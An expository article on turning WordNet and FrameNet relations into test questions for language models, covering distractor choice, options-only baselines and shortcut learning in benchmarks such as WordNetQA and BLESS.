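# WordNet and lexical semantic relations as a basis for testing how language models understand relations between meanings

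## What WordNet and FrameNet record, and how a relation becomes a test question

WordNet is a lexical database, or electronic dictionary, of English that records what words mean and how their meanings relate to one another. For example, it records that trousers are a kind of garment, a brim is part of a hat, and wet is the opposite of dry. FrameNet, another database, describes types of events and situations and the parts that people and things play in them. Linguists and psychologists built both long before today's language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by predicting it word by word. Because the databases state relations explicitly, researchers can turn an entry into a question with a known answer and test whether a model has learned the relation.

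A model can often answer correctly without understanding the relation being tested. "Trousers" often appears near "garment" in text, but it also appears near "belt". A model that had learned only these co-occurrences would connect trousers with both, and would have no basis for treating one as a category and the other as an accessory. A useful question has an answer that depends on which relation holds between the words. To write one, a test builder needs to know which relations the databases contain and how they work.

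### The structure of WordNet

The psychologist George A. Miller started WordNet at Princeton University in 1985. In *Introduction to WordNet*, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) objected that alphabetical dictionaries group words by spelling and scatter words with similar meanings. They based WordNet's design on theories of how people store words in memory. Experiments in the late 1960s had suggested that this memory is hierarchical. People confirmed that a canary sings faster than they confirmed that it flies, and they took longer still to confirm that it has skin, as if they had to go from canary to bird and then from bird to animal. WordNet kept the hierarchy, although critics have since disputed the experiments and the theory behind them.

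The basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share one sense. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, gives the example of the noun "leaf", which belongs to three synsets: one with "foliage", for the plant organ; one with "folio", for a sheet of paper; and one of its own, for the hinged flap of a table. Links connect the synsets to each other, and most synsets also have a gloss, a short definition in ordinary prose. In principle the links could replace the glosses, since one can define a sugar maple as a maple with certain parts and properties, but Miller conceded that WordNet did not have enough relations for that. A program that only follows links will therefore miss much of what WordNet records about a word.

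Princeton has stopped developing WordNet, and Open English Wordnet, an open-source successor, continues the work. The project reports that its 2025 edition has 135,969 words in 107,519 synsets, with 355,064 relations. According to the project's *Downloads* page, the edition is dated 31 December 2025 and is smaller than the previous one because the editors moved proper nouns to a separate resource. A "Plus" version, which keeps a curated selection of names, has 120,564 synsets, about as many as the 2024 edition. The project adds automatically generated entries only after a person has checked them, which matters if the entries are used as an answer key. The choice of edition also matters, because the 2024 release introduced a new hierarchy for verbs, and a question about verbs written from an older release may no longer have the same answer.

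### The relations and their logic

A relation is symmetric if it holds in both directions. It is transitive if it holds from A to C whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C. Two relations are inverses if each reverses the direction of the other. Miller describes synonymy and antonymy as symmetric and hyponymy as transitive. Most of the other properties in the table follow from what the relations mean.

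| Relation | Example | Symmetric? | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy (same meaning) | pipe, tube | Yes | Only within one synset |
| Antonymy (opposite) | wet, dry | Yes | No |
| Hyponymy (kind of); inverse: hypernymy | maple, tree | No | Yes |
| Meronymy (part of); inverse: holonymy | brim, hat | No | Not in general |
| Troponymy (manner of, for verbs); inverse: hypernymy between verbs | march, walk | No | Yes |
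| Entailment (between verbs) | snore, sleep | No | Yes |

WordNet relies mostly on hyponymy, which arranges nouns in deep hierarchies. A sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree and a tree is a plant, so a sugar maple is a plant. Test builders call each step a hop. Two synsets directly under the same hypernym, such as wolf and dog, are sister terms. WordNet does not need to store that relation separately, since a program can find a word's sisters by going one step up and one step down again. Verbs have a similar but much shallower hierarchy, in which to march is to walk in a particular manner. Adjectives are grouped around pairs of opposites rather than in a hierarchy, with "steaming" attached to "hot" and "chilly" to "cold".

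Two entries under "Transitive?" need explanation. "Leaf" is a synonym of "foliage" in one sense and of "folio" in another, so "foliage" and "folio" are not synonyms. Meronymy, according to Miller, covers three types of part: components (the brim of a hat), substances (the gin in a martini) and members (a ship in a fleet). A chain of components usually holds, as from finger to hand to arm, but a chain that mixes types usually doesn't. For example, a keel is a component of a ship and the ship is a member of a fleet, but the keel is not a member of the fleet.

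These properties determine which questions a test can include. Transitivity allows questions that take two or three steps to answer. Asymmetry allows the same pair of words to appear in both orders with different answers, since trousers are a kind of garment but a garment is not a kind of trousers. *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2017) separates three tasks. In the detection task, a system receives two words and outputs 1 if they stand in the "kind of" relation, in either order, and 0 otherwise. In the direction task, the relation is known to hold, and the system outputs 1 or −1 depending on which word is more general. The combined task has all three outputs. Detection alone is a weak test because a system may do well at it using only a score for how similar two words are. That score is the same in either order, so the system can't use it to tell which word is more general.

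Similarity is a poor guide even to whether one thing is a type of another. Vulić and colleagues give the example of mouse and rat, which score 7.78 out of 10 in a well-known collection of human similarity ratings. When they asked people to what degree a mouse is a type of rat, the score was 2.22.

WordNet treats category membership as all or nothing, but the main finding of Vulić and colleagues was that people judge it by degree. At least ten native speakers rated each of 2,616 pairs, and they judged talking a more typical way of communicating than touching or praying. The raters agreed closely (correlations around 0.85), so these differences of degree were not noise. On average they still gave the highest scores to the pairs that WordNet lists as hyponym and hypernym, so a yes-or-no answer key is safe enough for clear cases. It is less safe for marginal members of a category and for abstract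 nouns such as fear, for which it is much harder to find a chain of categories as firm as conifer, tree, plant and organism.

### Where the roles are

None of these relations describes who does what in an event, such as a cook heating food or a person wearing trousers. Semantic roles, such as agent (the one who acts), patient (the one affected) and instrument (the tool), describe this, but WordNet has few of them. It links some nouns to verbs with the same stem, and Open English Wordnet has included such morphosemantic links since 2023. The link between "director" and "direct" comes close to an agent role, but links of this kind cannot join words with different stems, such as "trousers" and "wear". EuroWordNet, a project that built and connected wordnets for several European languages, defined explicit links for agents, patients and instruments. Its wordnets are not freely available, which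 makes them a poor basis for a public test.

Fuller records of roles are in FrameNet, VerbNet and PropBank. FrameNet comes from the linguist Charles Fillmore's theory that people understand a word by way of the situation it evokes. A frame describes one type of situation together with its participants and props. In the project's manual, Ruppenhofer, Ellsworth and colleagues (2016), in *FrameNet II*, give the frame Apply_heat as an example. It has these roles, among others:

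- **Cook**: the person who does the heating
- **Food**: what the person heats
- **Heating_instrument**: what the person heats it with

In FrameNet, verbs such as "bake", "boil" and "steam" evoke the Apply_heat frame. Annotators mark the frame's roles in example sentences. In "Matilde fried the catfish in a heavy iron skillet", Matilde is the Cook, the catfish is the Food and the skillet is the Heating_instrument.

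A participant can keep the same role when its place in the sentence changes. The *Commerce_buy* entry in PreMOn, an online edition of several such databases, lists the roles Buyer, Seller, Goods and Money, and gives the example "Abby bought a car from Robin for $5,000." If the sentence used "sell" instead, Robin would be the subject and Abby would come after the verb, but Abby would still be the Buyer. Asking who now has the car therefore tests whether a model can identify the roles. If the questions are split evenly between the two verbs, a model that always picks the first name will get half of them wrong.

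Garat, Moncecchi and Wonsever (2025), in *Exploring In-Context Learning for Frame-Semantic Parsing*, report that FrameNet contains more than 1,220 frames and 13,600 lexical units. A lexical unit is one word in one sense. Each frame has core roles, which are essential to its meaning, and other roles that are circumstantial. In the Killing frame, the Killer, the Victim and the Instrument are core roles, but the time and place are not. Garat and colleagues also found gaps in the annotation. In one sentence about a murder, FrameNet's annotators had left the blunt instrument unmarked, so a model that labelled it correctly would have been penalised. A test built from FrameNet will contain such errors unless people recheck the items.

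VerbNet groups verbs into classes that share roles and grammar, and PropBank numbers the roles of each verb sense. The University of Colorado's *wear-v; 3 Senses* matches "wear" as in wearing a silk suit to a VerbNet class for dressing, the FrameNet frame Wearing, the PropBank entry wear.01 and five separate WordNet senses. In wear.01, the first role is the wearer and the second is the clothing. Coverage is uneven, since "wear" as in tyre treads that will wear for years has a sense in WordNet but no counterpart in the other three.

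FrameNet also has a frame for the noun. *Clothing*, as given in PreMOn, lists a Wearer, a Garment, its Style and Material, and the Body_location it covers. WordNet records what kind of thing trousers are and what parts they have, and FrameNet adds the wearer. Test builders have used frames too. *FrameBench* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish situations that the same verb can describe.

### From trousers to a test question

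"Trousers" makes a convenient worked example because it has only one sense, so nobody can blame a wrong answer on ambiguity. HyperDic's *trousers*, a page in an online dictionary with WordNet's content, has the gloss "a garment extending from the waist to the knee or ankle", and the gloss goes on to mention that each leg has its own covering. Below trousers in the hierarchy are jeans, breeches, shorts and chinos. Among the parts are the seat, the legs and the zip. Going upward, the chain looks like this:

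jeans → trousers → garment → clothing → covering → … → entity

In WordNet, "trousers" is one step below "garment", and "jeans" is two steps below it. The top of the chain is of little use to a test builder because every noun hierarchy ends at "entity", which makes trousers, glaciers and opinions all kinds of entity.

The link from trousers to garment gives a simple question. What remains is to choose the wrong answers, or distractors. The easiest method is to draw nouns at random:

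*Trousers are a kind of:* (a) glacier (b) garment (c) trumpet (d) opinion

The alternative is to use sister terms. HyperDic's *garment* lists several dozen kinds of garment, and three of them will do:

*Trousers are a kind of:* (a) skirt (b) garment (c) sweater (d) scarf

The question with random distractors barely tests hypernymy. "Garment" is the only option related to trousers, so a model could answer every question of this kind correctly by association, without knowing what "a kind of" means. With sister terms as distractors, all four options are about clothes. Skirts and trousers are often mentioned in the same sentences, so association no longer singles out the right answer and may well favour a wrong one. The model has to distinguish the category that trousers belong to from other members of that category. Experiments with WordNetQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with wrong answers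 from nearby in WordNet, have measured how much harder this makes the questions.

However, the sister-term question has its own flaw, because someone who saw only the four options would probably guess the answer. Skirts, sweaters and scarves are all garments, so "garment" stands out as the only general term. Careful test builders therefore run an options-only baseline, in which a model sees the answers without the question. If the model scores above chance, which is 25% with four options, the options contain clues to the answer.

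One repair is to draw the distractors from the sisters of "garment", such as footwear, so that all the options are about equally general. Another is to turn the question round:

*Which of these has a separate covering for each leg?* (a) skirt (b) trousers (c) sweater (d) scarf

Now all the options are at the same level and none stands out. But the question now tests whether the model can match a word to its gloss, and no longer whether it knows the category.

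A person also needs to check the list of sisters. Besides skirts and scarves, HyperDic's kinds of garment include laundry, mending, hand-me-downs and reversibles. These are sisters of trousers in WordNet, but they would make bad distractors. Trousers can also be laundry or hand-me-downs, for example, so a sensible person could defend those options as right answers. A program that picks sisters without this check will sometimes write a question with two correct options and mark one of them wrong.

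### The TOEFL synonym test and BLESS

Test designers did not always choose distractors this carefully. For years the most common benchmark in this area was a set of 80 synonym questions from TOEFL, an English exam for foreign learners. Landauer and Dumais brought the set into computational linguistics in 1997. Each question has a target word and four options. For "levied", the options are "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated", and the answer is "imposed".

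Baroni and Lenci (2011), in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*, objected that the test covers only synonymy, an odd choice because synonymy is rare and many linguists doubt that true synonyms exist. They also pointed out that, with 80 questions, one extra correct answer raises the score by 1.25 percentage points, which makes small differences between models look larger than they are. Their most serious complaint was that nobody knew how the examiners had chosen the wrong options, and Baroni and Lenci could find no pattern. For "percentage" the wrong options include "volume" and "sample", which are fairly close in meaning, while for "annals" they are "home", "trail" and "song", which are not close at all. The overall score therefore combines the ability to pick a related word out of unrelated ones with the ability to pick the most closely related word out of several, and the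 two can't be separated afterwards.

Their alternative, BLESS, does not ask for a right answer. It takes 200 concrete nouns, half of them living things and half not, and surrounds each with words in known relations to it. For "alligator" these include:

| Type of word | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypernym | animal |
| Sister term, in a broad sense | lizard |
| Part | mouth |
| Attribute | aquatic |
| Event | swim |

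Each noun also has random nouns, adjectives and verbs as controls. Baroni and Lenci matched these to the related words in frequency, so that a model could not tell the two groups apart by frequency alone. Because a randomly drawn word can happen to be related, they showed about 15,000 of the random pairs to crowd workers and kept the 12,000 or so that every rater judged unrelated. They left out synonyms, partly because they could not find convincing ones for 200 concrete nouns.

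They then used BLESS to test distributional models, which represent each word by counts of the words or documents it occurs with and compare those counts to measure how similar two words are. For each noun, they checked which type of word was most similar to it. A model that counted the two nearest content words on either side ranked sister terms first, clearly ahead of events, hypernyms and parts, followed by attributes and then random words. A model with a twenty-word window also ranked sister terms first, as did a model that counted shared documents, though the latter did so by a smaller margin.

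Group size does not explain why sisters scored higher than hypernyms in BLESS. Nouns there have about 17 sisters and 7 hypernyms on average, and Baroni and Lenci took each model's highest-scoring candidate of every type, which gave sisters more chances to score well. But when they ran a baseline that depended only on group size, random nouns scored highest, because they are more numerous still.

On the trousers question, a program of this type would tend to rate "skirt" as closer than "garment". It would do well with the random distractors but badly with the sister terms, possibly worse than a blind guess. These models only counted neighbouring words, and current language models do much more, so the result does not predict how a current model would score. It does show that choosing a sister term is a mistake to look for, which is a good reason to include sister terms among the wrong answers.

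### What "comprehension" can mean

A test of relations can ask for at least four different things, and people tend to call all of them comprehension.

The trousers questions above are multiple choice, which makes them easy to score, but a model may answer by rejecting three options without any positive reason for choosing the fourth. Asking it to complete the sentence "trousers are a kind of …" leaves no options to eliminate but makes scoring harder. WordNet lists "garment" as the direct hypernym and "clothing" one level above it, so a marker who accepts only the direct hypernym will mark "clothing" wrong even though it is a good answer.

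A third possibility is to ask a question that requires an inference. Suppose a museum wraps every garment in its collection in tissue paper, and the collection includes a pair of trousers. Does the museum wrap the trousers? It does, because trousers are garments, a relation the text never states. This is an implicit relational question. It is harder to answer by rote than it looks, because the direction of the inference varies. If Ana bought trousers, she bought a garment, so that inference goes from the specific to the general. The museum example goes from the general to the specific, and if the museum wrapped every pair of trousers, nothing would follow about its scarves. A model that had only learned to replace a word with its hypernym would get some of these questions right and others wrong.

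Finally, a test can present two words or two definitions and ask the model to name the relation between them. This requires knowing the relation and the term for it. Most people could answer the museum question but have never heard of a hypernym, so a model that fails to name a relation may lack only the terminology. That failure is weaker evidence that the model doesn't understand the relation than a wrong answer to the museum question would be.

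## WordNetQA: multiple-choice questions with wrong answers taken from nearby in WordNet

Richardson and Sabharwal (2019), in *What Does My QA Model Know?*, wrote a program that generates tens of thousands of multiple-choice questions about word meanings. Question-answering models were then doing well on school science exams, where many questions depend on what a word means or what kind of thing it names. In a sample from one science benchmark, about 20% of the questions needed a definition and 18% needed a "kind of" link. But an exam question usually tests several things at once, so a good exam score doesn't show that a model knows definitions or "kind of" links. Richardson and Sabharwal wanted questions that each test one relation at a known level of difficulty. They called the result WordNetQA and built a companion set, DictionaryQA, from an ordinary dictionary.

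### From a WordNet entry to a question

The program treats WordNet as a list of triples. Each triple has a relation, a starting concept and whatever the relation leads to. One triple connects trousers to garment by a "kind of" link, and others connect trousers to its gloss, to the words in its synset and to an example sentence. Templates with blanks turn the triples into questions. The template for hypernymy runs roughly like this:

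*In [sentence], the word [word] is best described as a type of:* [hypernym], defined as [gloss]

In the hyponymy template, the correct answer is a more specific type instead, and in two others it is a definition or a set of synonyms. The example sentence shows which sense of the word is meant. For instance, "he cashed a check at the bank" refers to the financial kind of bank. Requiring an example sentence also limits the number of questions, because only about 33,000 of WordNet's roughly 117,000 synsets have one.

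The right answer can be several links away. For a concept *c*, the program collects everything it can reach by going up, or by going down:

HOPS(*c*, ↑) = the direct hypernyms *c′* of *c*, together with HOPS(*c′*, ↑) for each *c′*

For trousers, the upward set includes garment, clothing, consumer goods and commodity, and each is the right answer to a separate question. The program stops after five hops by default because most synsets have chains of five hops or fewer.

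Every question has five options, so the program needs four distractors. For a hypernymy question, some of them come from the opposite direction, HOPS(*c*, ↓), which for trousers would include jeans. Others come from the sister family:

SISTER<sub>ℓ</sub>(*c*) = everything up to ℓ − 1 links below a sister of *c*, including the sister itself

Setting ℓ = 1 gives only the sisters of trousers, such as skirt and scarf, and ℓ = 2 adds the direct hyponyms of those sisters, such as miniskirt. The program also makes versions with random distractors for comparison.

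Richardson and Sabharwal illustrate the method with the verb "count" in the sentence "The toddler could count". The right answer is "recite event", because in WordNet this sense of "count" is a way of reciting. One distractor is "spell event", a sister of "count" because spelling is also a way of reciting. Another is "misspell event", one level below "spell". All three options suit a sentence about a small child learning something, so the topic of the sentence does not identify the answer.

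The program can repeat a question with different distractors, which makes the sets much larger than the number of distinct questions:

| Question type | Distinct questions | Including versions with other distractors | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 19,705 | 35,094 | 7,849 |
| Hyponymy | 6,697 | 35,243 | 3,452 |
| Synonymy | 28,254 | 91,069 | 15,632 |
| Definitions | 31,380 | 148,662 | 15,159 |
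| Word sense (DictionaryQA) | about 7,000 | – | about 7,000 |

DictionaryQA comes from GCIDE, a free dictionary based largely on the 1913 edition of Webster's. GCIDE has no "kind of" links, so DictionaryQA tests only whether a model can pick the definition that fits a word in a given sentence. The distractors are the word's other definitions, plus random ones if the word has too few. For "gift" in "the gift of wit", a model has to choose "a special talent" over "a present".

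### How RoBERTa did

The strongest model in the study was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is very small by today's standards. Richardson and Sabharwal trained it on a set of reading-comprehension exams and then on about 34,600 science questions. They tested it on the new questions zero-shot, with no training on the new task, and again after fine-tuning it on a few examples of that task. The options-only column in the table shows the scores of a version of RoBERTa that received the five options without the question. Blind guessing scores about 20%.

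| Question type | Options only | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 28.6% | 77.1% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| Synonymy | 40.1% | 64.2% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| Hypernymy | 57.3% | 71.0% | 87.7% | 96% |
| Hyponymy | 37.5% | 58.6% | 89.4% | 95.5% |
| Word sense | 31.7% | 55.1% | 85.9% | 95.6% |

The zero-shot scores were high for the time. No earlier type of network did nearly as well without training on these questions, and several scored close to chance. A simple program that chose the option whose words were most similar to those in the question got 33.0% on hypernymy and 28.8% on hyponymy, so word similarity alone was usually not enough to tell the right answer from the nearby distractors.

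But the averages depend heavily on which distractors are used. In one comparison, RoBERTa's zero-shot accuracy was 88% with random distractors and 64% with distractors one link above or below the concept. Sister terms one hop away were about as hard. Using only random distractors would have made RoBERTa appear to have nearly mastered the material.

Accuracy also fell when the answer was further away in WordNet. On hyponymy questions with the nearest sister distractors, RoBERTa got 47% right when the answer was one hop below the word in the question and 15% when it was four hops below. Since 15% is worse than guessing, the model tended to choose the wrong options. One likely reason is that a word four hops down is often rare and specific, while a sister term is close in meaning to the word in the question. Models that only counted neighbouring words showed the same bias towards sister terms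 on BLESS.

Richardson and Sabharwal take the decline as evidence that these models could do little multi-hop inference. That may be right, but rarer words could also explain the decline, because they are harder to recognise even for a model that doesn't reason in steps. We can't tell which explanation is correct from the hop count.

### Inoculation

A model may fail zero-shot because it hasn't learned that spelling is a way of reciting, or because it has learned this but mishandles a phrase like "recite event". To find out which, Richardson and Sabharwal used a method called inoculation. They continued training the model on a small number of the new questions, at most 3,000, while checking whether it could still answer its original science questions. They repeated the training with different settings and kept the version with the highest average of its scores on the new and original questions.

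The idea is that a few hundred examples can teach a model the format of a question but not thousands of facts about words. If the model improves quickly and still does well on the science questions, it probably had the knowledge already. The inoculation cost is the drop in its score on the science questions, in percentage points.

RoBERTa passed this check easily. After only 100 examples, its accuracy on two-hop hyponymy questions with random distractors rose from 59% to 77%. With up to 3,000 examples, it reached the scores in the table and lost 0.7 points for hypernymy and 1.6 for hyponymy. ESIM, an older kind of network, lost between 5 and 7 points on each question type and scored far lower, at 52.9% on hypernymy and 61.1% on hyponymy.

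Zero-shot scores can be misleading. BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, scored 27.0% on hyponymy before inoculation, barely better than guessing, and 88.0% afterwards. It is unlikely to have learned thousands of "kind of" links from so few examples. Even after inoculation, accuracy fell with more hops and closer distractors, so the unfamiliar format was not the only problem.

However, a few thousand examples are also enough to teach a model any regularity in the options, such as a tendency for the right answer to be the most general term. Improvement after inoculation is therefore good evidence of earlier knowledge only if the options don't give the answer away, and for hypernymy they did.

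### Getting every question about a concept right

Someone who knows what trousers are should recognise them as a garment whatever the wrong answers are. Richardson and Sabharwal therefore grouped the questions about each concept into a cluster, and counted a cluster as correct only if the model answered every question correctly. The trousers cluster uses the sentence "he had a sharp crease in his trousers" and includes all four right answers, from garment to commodity.

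RoBERTa's cluster accuracy after inoculation was 75.0% for definitions, 61.7% for synonymy, 54.0% for hypernymy and 36.7% for hyponymy. The hyponymy figure is less than half of the model's 81% accuracy on the same questions scored individually. Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that the model had only partial knowledge of most concepts.

The 36.7% figure makes RoBERTa look less consistent than it was, because hyponymy clusters average 11 questions. If a model with 81% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 11 right only about 10% of the time (0.81^11). Clusters vary in size, so the true baseline is somewhat higher, but 36.7% is probably still well above it. RoBERTa therefore seems to have made its errors mostly on certain concepts and to have answered questions about others quite reliably. Hypernymy clusters average only five questions, so it is also unsafe to compare cluster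 scores between relations.

Hyponymy has about two distinct questions per concept, each in about five versions. A model can therefore fail a cluster by answering a question correctly with one set of distractors and incorrectly with another. An ordinary accuracy score does not reveal this inconsistency.

### Answering without the question

For definitions, the options-only score was fairly close to the 20% expected from guessing. But on an early version of DictionaryQA, even a simple options-only baseline scored 56%. This was partly because every right answer came from a dictionary entry with an example sentence, while some distractors came from entries without one. Definitions in the two kinds of entry evidently read differently. After Richardson and Sabharwal removed those distractors, the baseline's score fell to 32%.

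This treatment did not work for hypernymy. Given only the answer options, RoBERTa scored 57.3%, higher than some older networks that also saw the question. It got 34.6% of the hypernymy clusters completely right, so strict scoring does not solve the problem. Richardson and Sabharwal tried several ways of filtering the questions and of removing overlaps in answers between the training and test sets. None worked, and they wrote that the nature of the bias was still unclear.

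The way the distractors are chosen may explain this. In a hypernymy question, the right answer is above the concept in WordNet, while the nearby distractors are the concept's sisters or terms below the concept or its sisters. The right answer is therefore usually the most general of the five options, as "garment" was among skirt, sweater and scarf. In a hyponymy question, the right answer is specific, but so are many of the sister distractors. This makes the answer harder to identify by its generality, which would fit the lower options-only score of 37.5%.

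Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) had already described a version of this problem in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*. They studied classifiers that receive two words, each represented by the contexts it occurs in, and learn from labelled examples whether one is a hypernym of the other. They used BLESS and four other datasets. On BLESS, a classifier given only the identity of the second word scored 0.960 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Adding the contexts of both words left the score at 0.960. The classifier could score well without comparing "dog" with "animal", because "animal" was nearly always the second word of a correct pair. Levy and colleagues call this lexical memorisation. On the other datasets, adding the contexts raised F1 by between 0.07 and 0.16.

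When no word appeared in both the training and the test set, the best score on BLESS fell to 0.665, and a classifier that looked only at the second word still scored 0.637. So the classifiers had learned what a typical category word looks like, not just a list of words, but they were still mostly ignoring the first word in each pair.

In the most direct test, Levy and colleagues shuffled correct pairs to produce false ones, such as banana and animal, which a classifier that had learned the relation would reject. The classifiers accepted false pairs at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted true ones, so one that recognised 80% of the true pairs would also accept about 75% of the false ones.

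The mathematics explains why. In the simplest case, the classifier adds a score for the first word to a score for the second and accepts the pair if the total is above a threshold. Nothing in the sum depends on how the two words fit together. It follows that:

score(banana, animal) + score(dog, fruit) = score(banana, fruit) + score(dog, animal)

If both pairs on the right are above the threshold, at least one pair on the left must be above it too. Such a classifier can't accept both true pairs and reject both false ones, however much data it has. Levy and colleagues added a term for the similarity between the two words, which reduced the ratio from 0.935 to 0.618 but improved overall scores only slightly.

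Other researchers found the same behaviour. In HyperLex, the collection of graded judgements described earlier, people gave the pair plant and animal 0.13 out of 10, but two models that Vulić and colleagues trained on such ratings gave it about 7. In *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations* (2016), a classifier mistook up to 100% of swapped pairs, such as dog and fruit, for true ones when the same words had appeared in its training data. Adding swapped pairs to the training data as negative examples largely fixed this, but the classifier's overall score fell from 90.7% to 84%, which suggests that part of the earlier score came from the shortcut.

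The more common remedy is to ensure that the training and test sets share no vocabulary, but this means discarding a lot of data. Levy and colleagues had to discard about half of each dataset. The examples used to tune a model's settings must also have a separate vocabulary. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) points out that tuning otherwise rewards memorisation.

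Even under strict separation, a classifier can still recognise a typical category word. *Relations such as Hypernymy* (2016) proposes that classifiers detect features that hypernyms share, rather than memorising individual hypernyms. Levy and colleagues had seen signs of this in their classifiers, which relied on contexts including "such" and "other", as in "animals such as dogs". This may be why removing repeated answers did not fix the hypernymy questions in WordNetQA. A model that has never encountered "garment" as a right answer can still tell that it is more general than "scarf".

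RoBERTa does not have the mathematical limitation of the older classifiers. It processes the question and an option together, so it can in principle take account of how they fit, though it may not do so on every question. After fine-tuning, it scored 87.7% on hypernymy, but 57.3% was achievable from the options alone. Its 89.4% on hyponymy is better evidence that it relates the option to the question, since the options alone were enough for only 37.5%.

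### Faulty questions and the human scores

Nobody checked most of the questions by hand. Richardson and Sabharwal call the data "silver-standard", meaning that they accepted some errors in return for having more questions. In one of their examples, the task is to pick a specific type of arrival in the context "they awaited her arrival". The right answer according to WordNet is "crash landing", but a sensible reader might well choose something else.

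Gaps in WordNet cause a different kind of error. The program relies on the assumption that a sister of "trousers" can't also be a hypernym of "trousers". This holds only if WordNet contains every link it should, and the hand-me-downs example showed that it doesn't always. Fine distinctions between senses also cause problems. GCIDE defines "gift" in one sense as anything given and in another as a bribe. In a sentence about a gift to a corrupt official, both definitions would be defensible, but the answer key would accept only one.

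Even a small share of faulty questions can greatly lower cluster accuracy. If 2% of the questions were faulty, about a fifth of all clusters with 11 questions would contain at least one, and a model that knew everything would probably fail many of those clusters. Richardson and Sabharwal acknowledge that their measure does not account for this.

The human scores show roughly how common disputed questions are. For definitions and synonyms, groups of five crowd workers answered a random sample of 500 questions, and Richardson and Sabharwal took the majority answer. That answer matched the key 91.2% of the time for definitions and 87.4% for synonyms. The workers had almost no training, so some mismatches are their mistakes, but in others the key may be at fault.

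The human scores of 96% for hypernymy and 95.5% for hyponymy are high partly because of how the questions were selected. Richardson and Sabharwal collected human answers and then removed questions that people had got wrong, which left about 2,000 questions in each test set. The scores therefore don't show that people find hypernyms easier than synonyms.

The filtering seems to have raised the model's score too. RoBERTa's zero-shot score for hypernymy was 53.2% on the unfiltered development questions and 71.0% on the filtered test questions. For definitions and synonyms, which had no such filter, the development and test scores differed by only about 3 points. RoBERTa apparently tended to miss the same questions that people did. Some of these were surely faulty and others just difficult, so removing them made the test easier as well as cleaner.

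### Newer models and misleading options

All of these scores are for models from 2018 and 2019, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would do on the same questions. Newer tests with carefully chosen wrong answers give a better idea.

*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (Tang, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) collects questions from five English-language admission and proficiency exams. One type, from the GRE, asks for two words that each complete a sentence with the same meaning. Some wrong options fit the sentence, but no other option gives it the same meaning. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 got 87.7% right, compared with an average of 81.5% for five students who had recently prepared for one of the exams. The student sample is small, and the questions came from published practice material that may have been in the model's training data. Still, the result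 gives little reason to think that near-synonyms alone are too hard for a recent model.

Idioms were harder for the models. *G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave them an idiom in one language and asked for the equivalent in another. Each question had three wrong answers: a word-for-word translation, an idiom that shares a prominent word with that translation, and an idiom that fits the context but means the opposite. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 65% across languages. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 53%, rising to 61% in reasoning mode, where it writes out intermediate steps. The models were generally biased towards the literal translation. In a control that showed them only the options, they had no significant preference for the right answer, so these scores are not inflated the way the hypernymy scores were.

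These scores may be somewhat too low, however. When three language models rated samples of the paired idioms, they rated only about 69% as fully equivalent, though 92% as at least partly so. Some of the answers marked wrong may therefore be reasonable. Idioms are also harder than a pair like trousers and garments, because an idiom's words don't reveal its meaning. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in both studies.

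### Shortcuts in 2025 and 2026

Better models are also better at guessing from the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models the options from three popular benchmarks without the questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, mostly with four options. Reasoning mode significantly improved accuracy with the questions included in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but it significantly improved options-only accuracy in just 15.

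Balepur and colleagues then read the reasoning that some of the models had written. Sometimes a model picked the odd one out. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, it correctly chose the engine as the only item not found in a kitchen. This strategy failed when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. More often, the models used relevant knowledge, and in many cases they tried to infer the missing question. On ARC, when a model did this, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning only as soft evidence, because it may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

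They argue that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw, because reconstructing a question takes skill. This is only partly reassuring for a test of relations. A model that picks "garment" from a list with skirt, sweater and scarf has to know that those three are garments, which is knowledge of hypernymy. But it hasn't shown that it knows anything about trousers, the subject of the question.

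Attempts to clean up a test can also fail unnoticed. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick right answers from the options alone. It reached 87% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset that other researchers had selected to reduce such problems. Those researchers had checked only by prompting models without the question. GoldenSwag does look better by that measure, but a trained model finds patterns that a prompted one misses. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options, the same small model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training.

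Richardson and Sabharwal trained their options-only baselines, which is the stricter check. On hypernymy, a baseline with simple word vectors scored 46.0% and one based on RoBERTa scored 57.3%. These scores are only a minimum for what a model can achieve from the options alone, and a current model might well score higher.

Even an option's popularity can be a cue to the right answer. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, found that always choosing the option most prevalent in Wikipedia scored up to 9% above chance on their exam questions. A program that takes rare words from WordNet as distractors could easily create the same cue. Baroni and Lenci matched the words in BLESS for frequency to avoid this problem.

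Having a language model write the distractors also causes problems. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models as judges to audit twelve benchmarks against rules that teachers use for exam questions. It also examined earlier repairs to benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, where model-written distractors had made the test harder, as intended, but some were implausible and others were correct answers. The judges agreed only moderately with human experts on writing errors, so the audit is better at finding suspicious questions than at counting them. It also found that models tend to score higher on questions that are available online. WordNetQA has been public for years, so a current model's high score on it might be inflated for the same reason.

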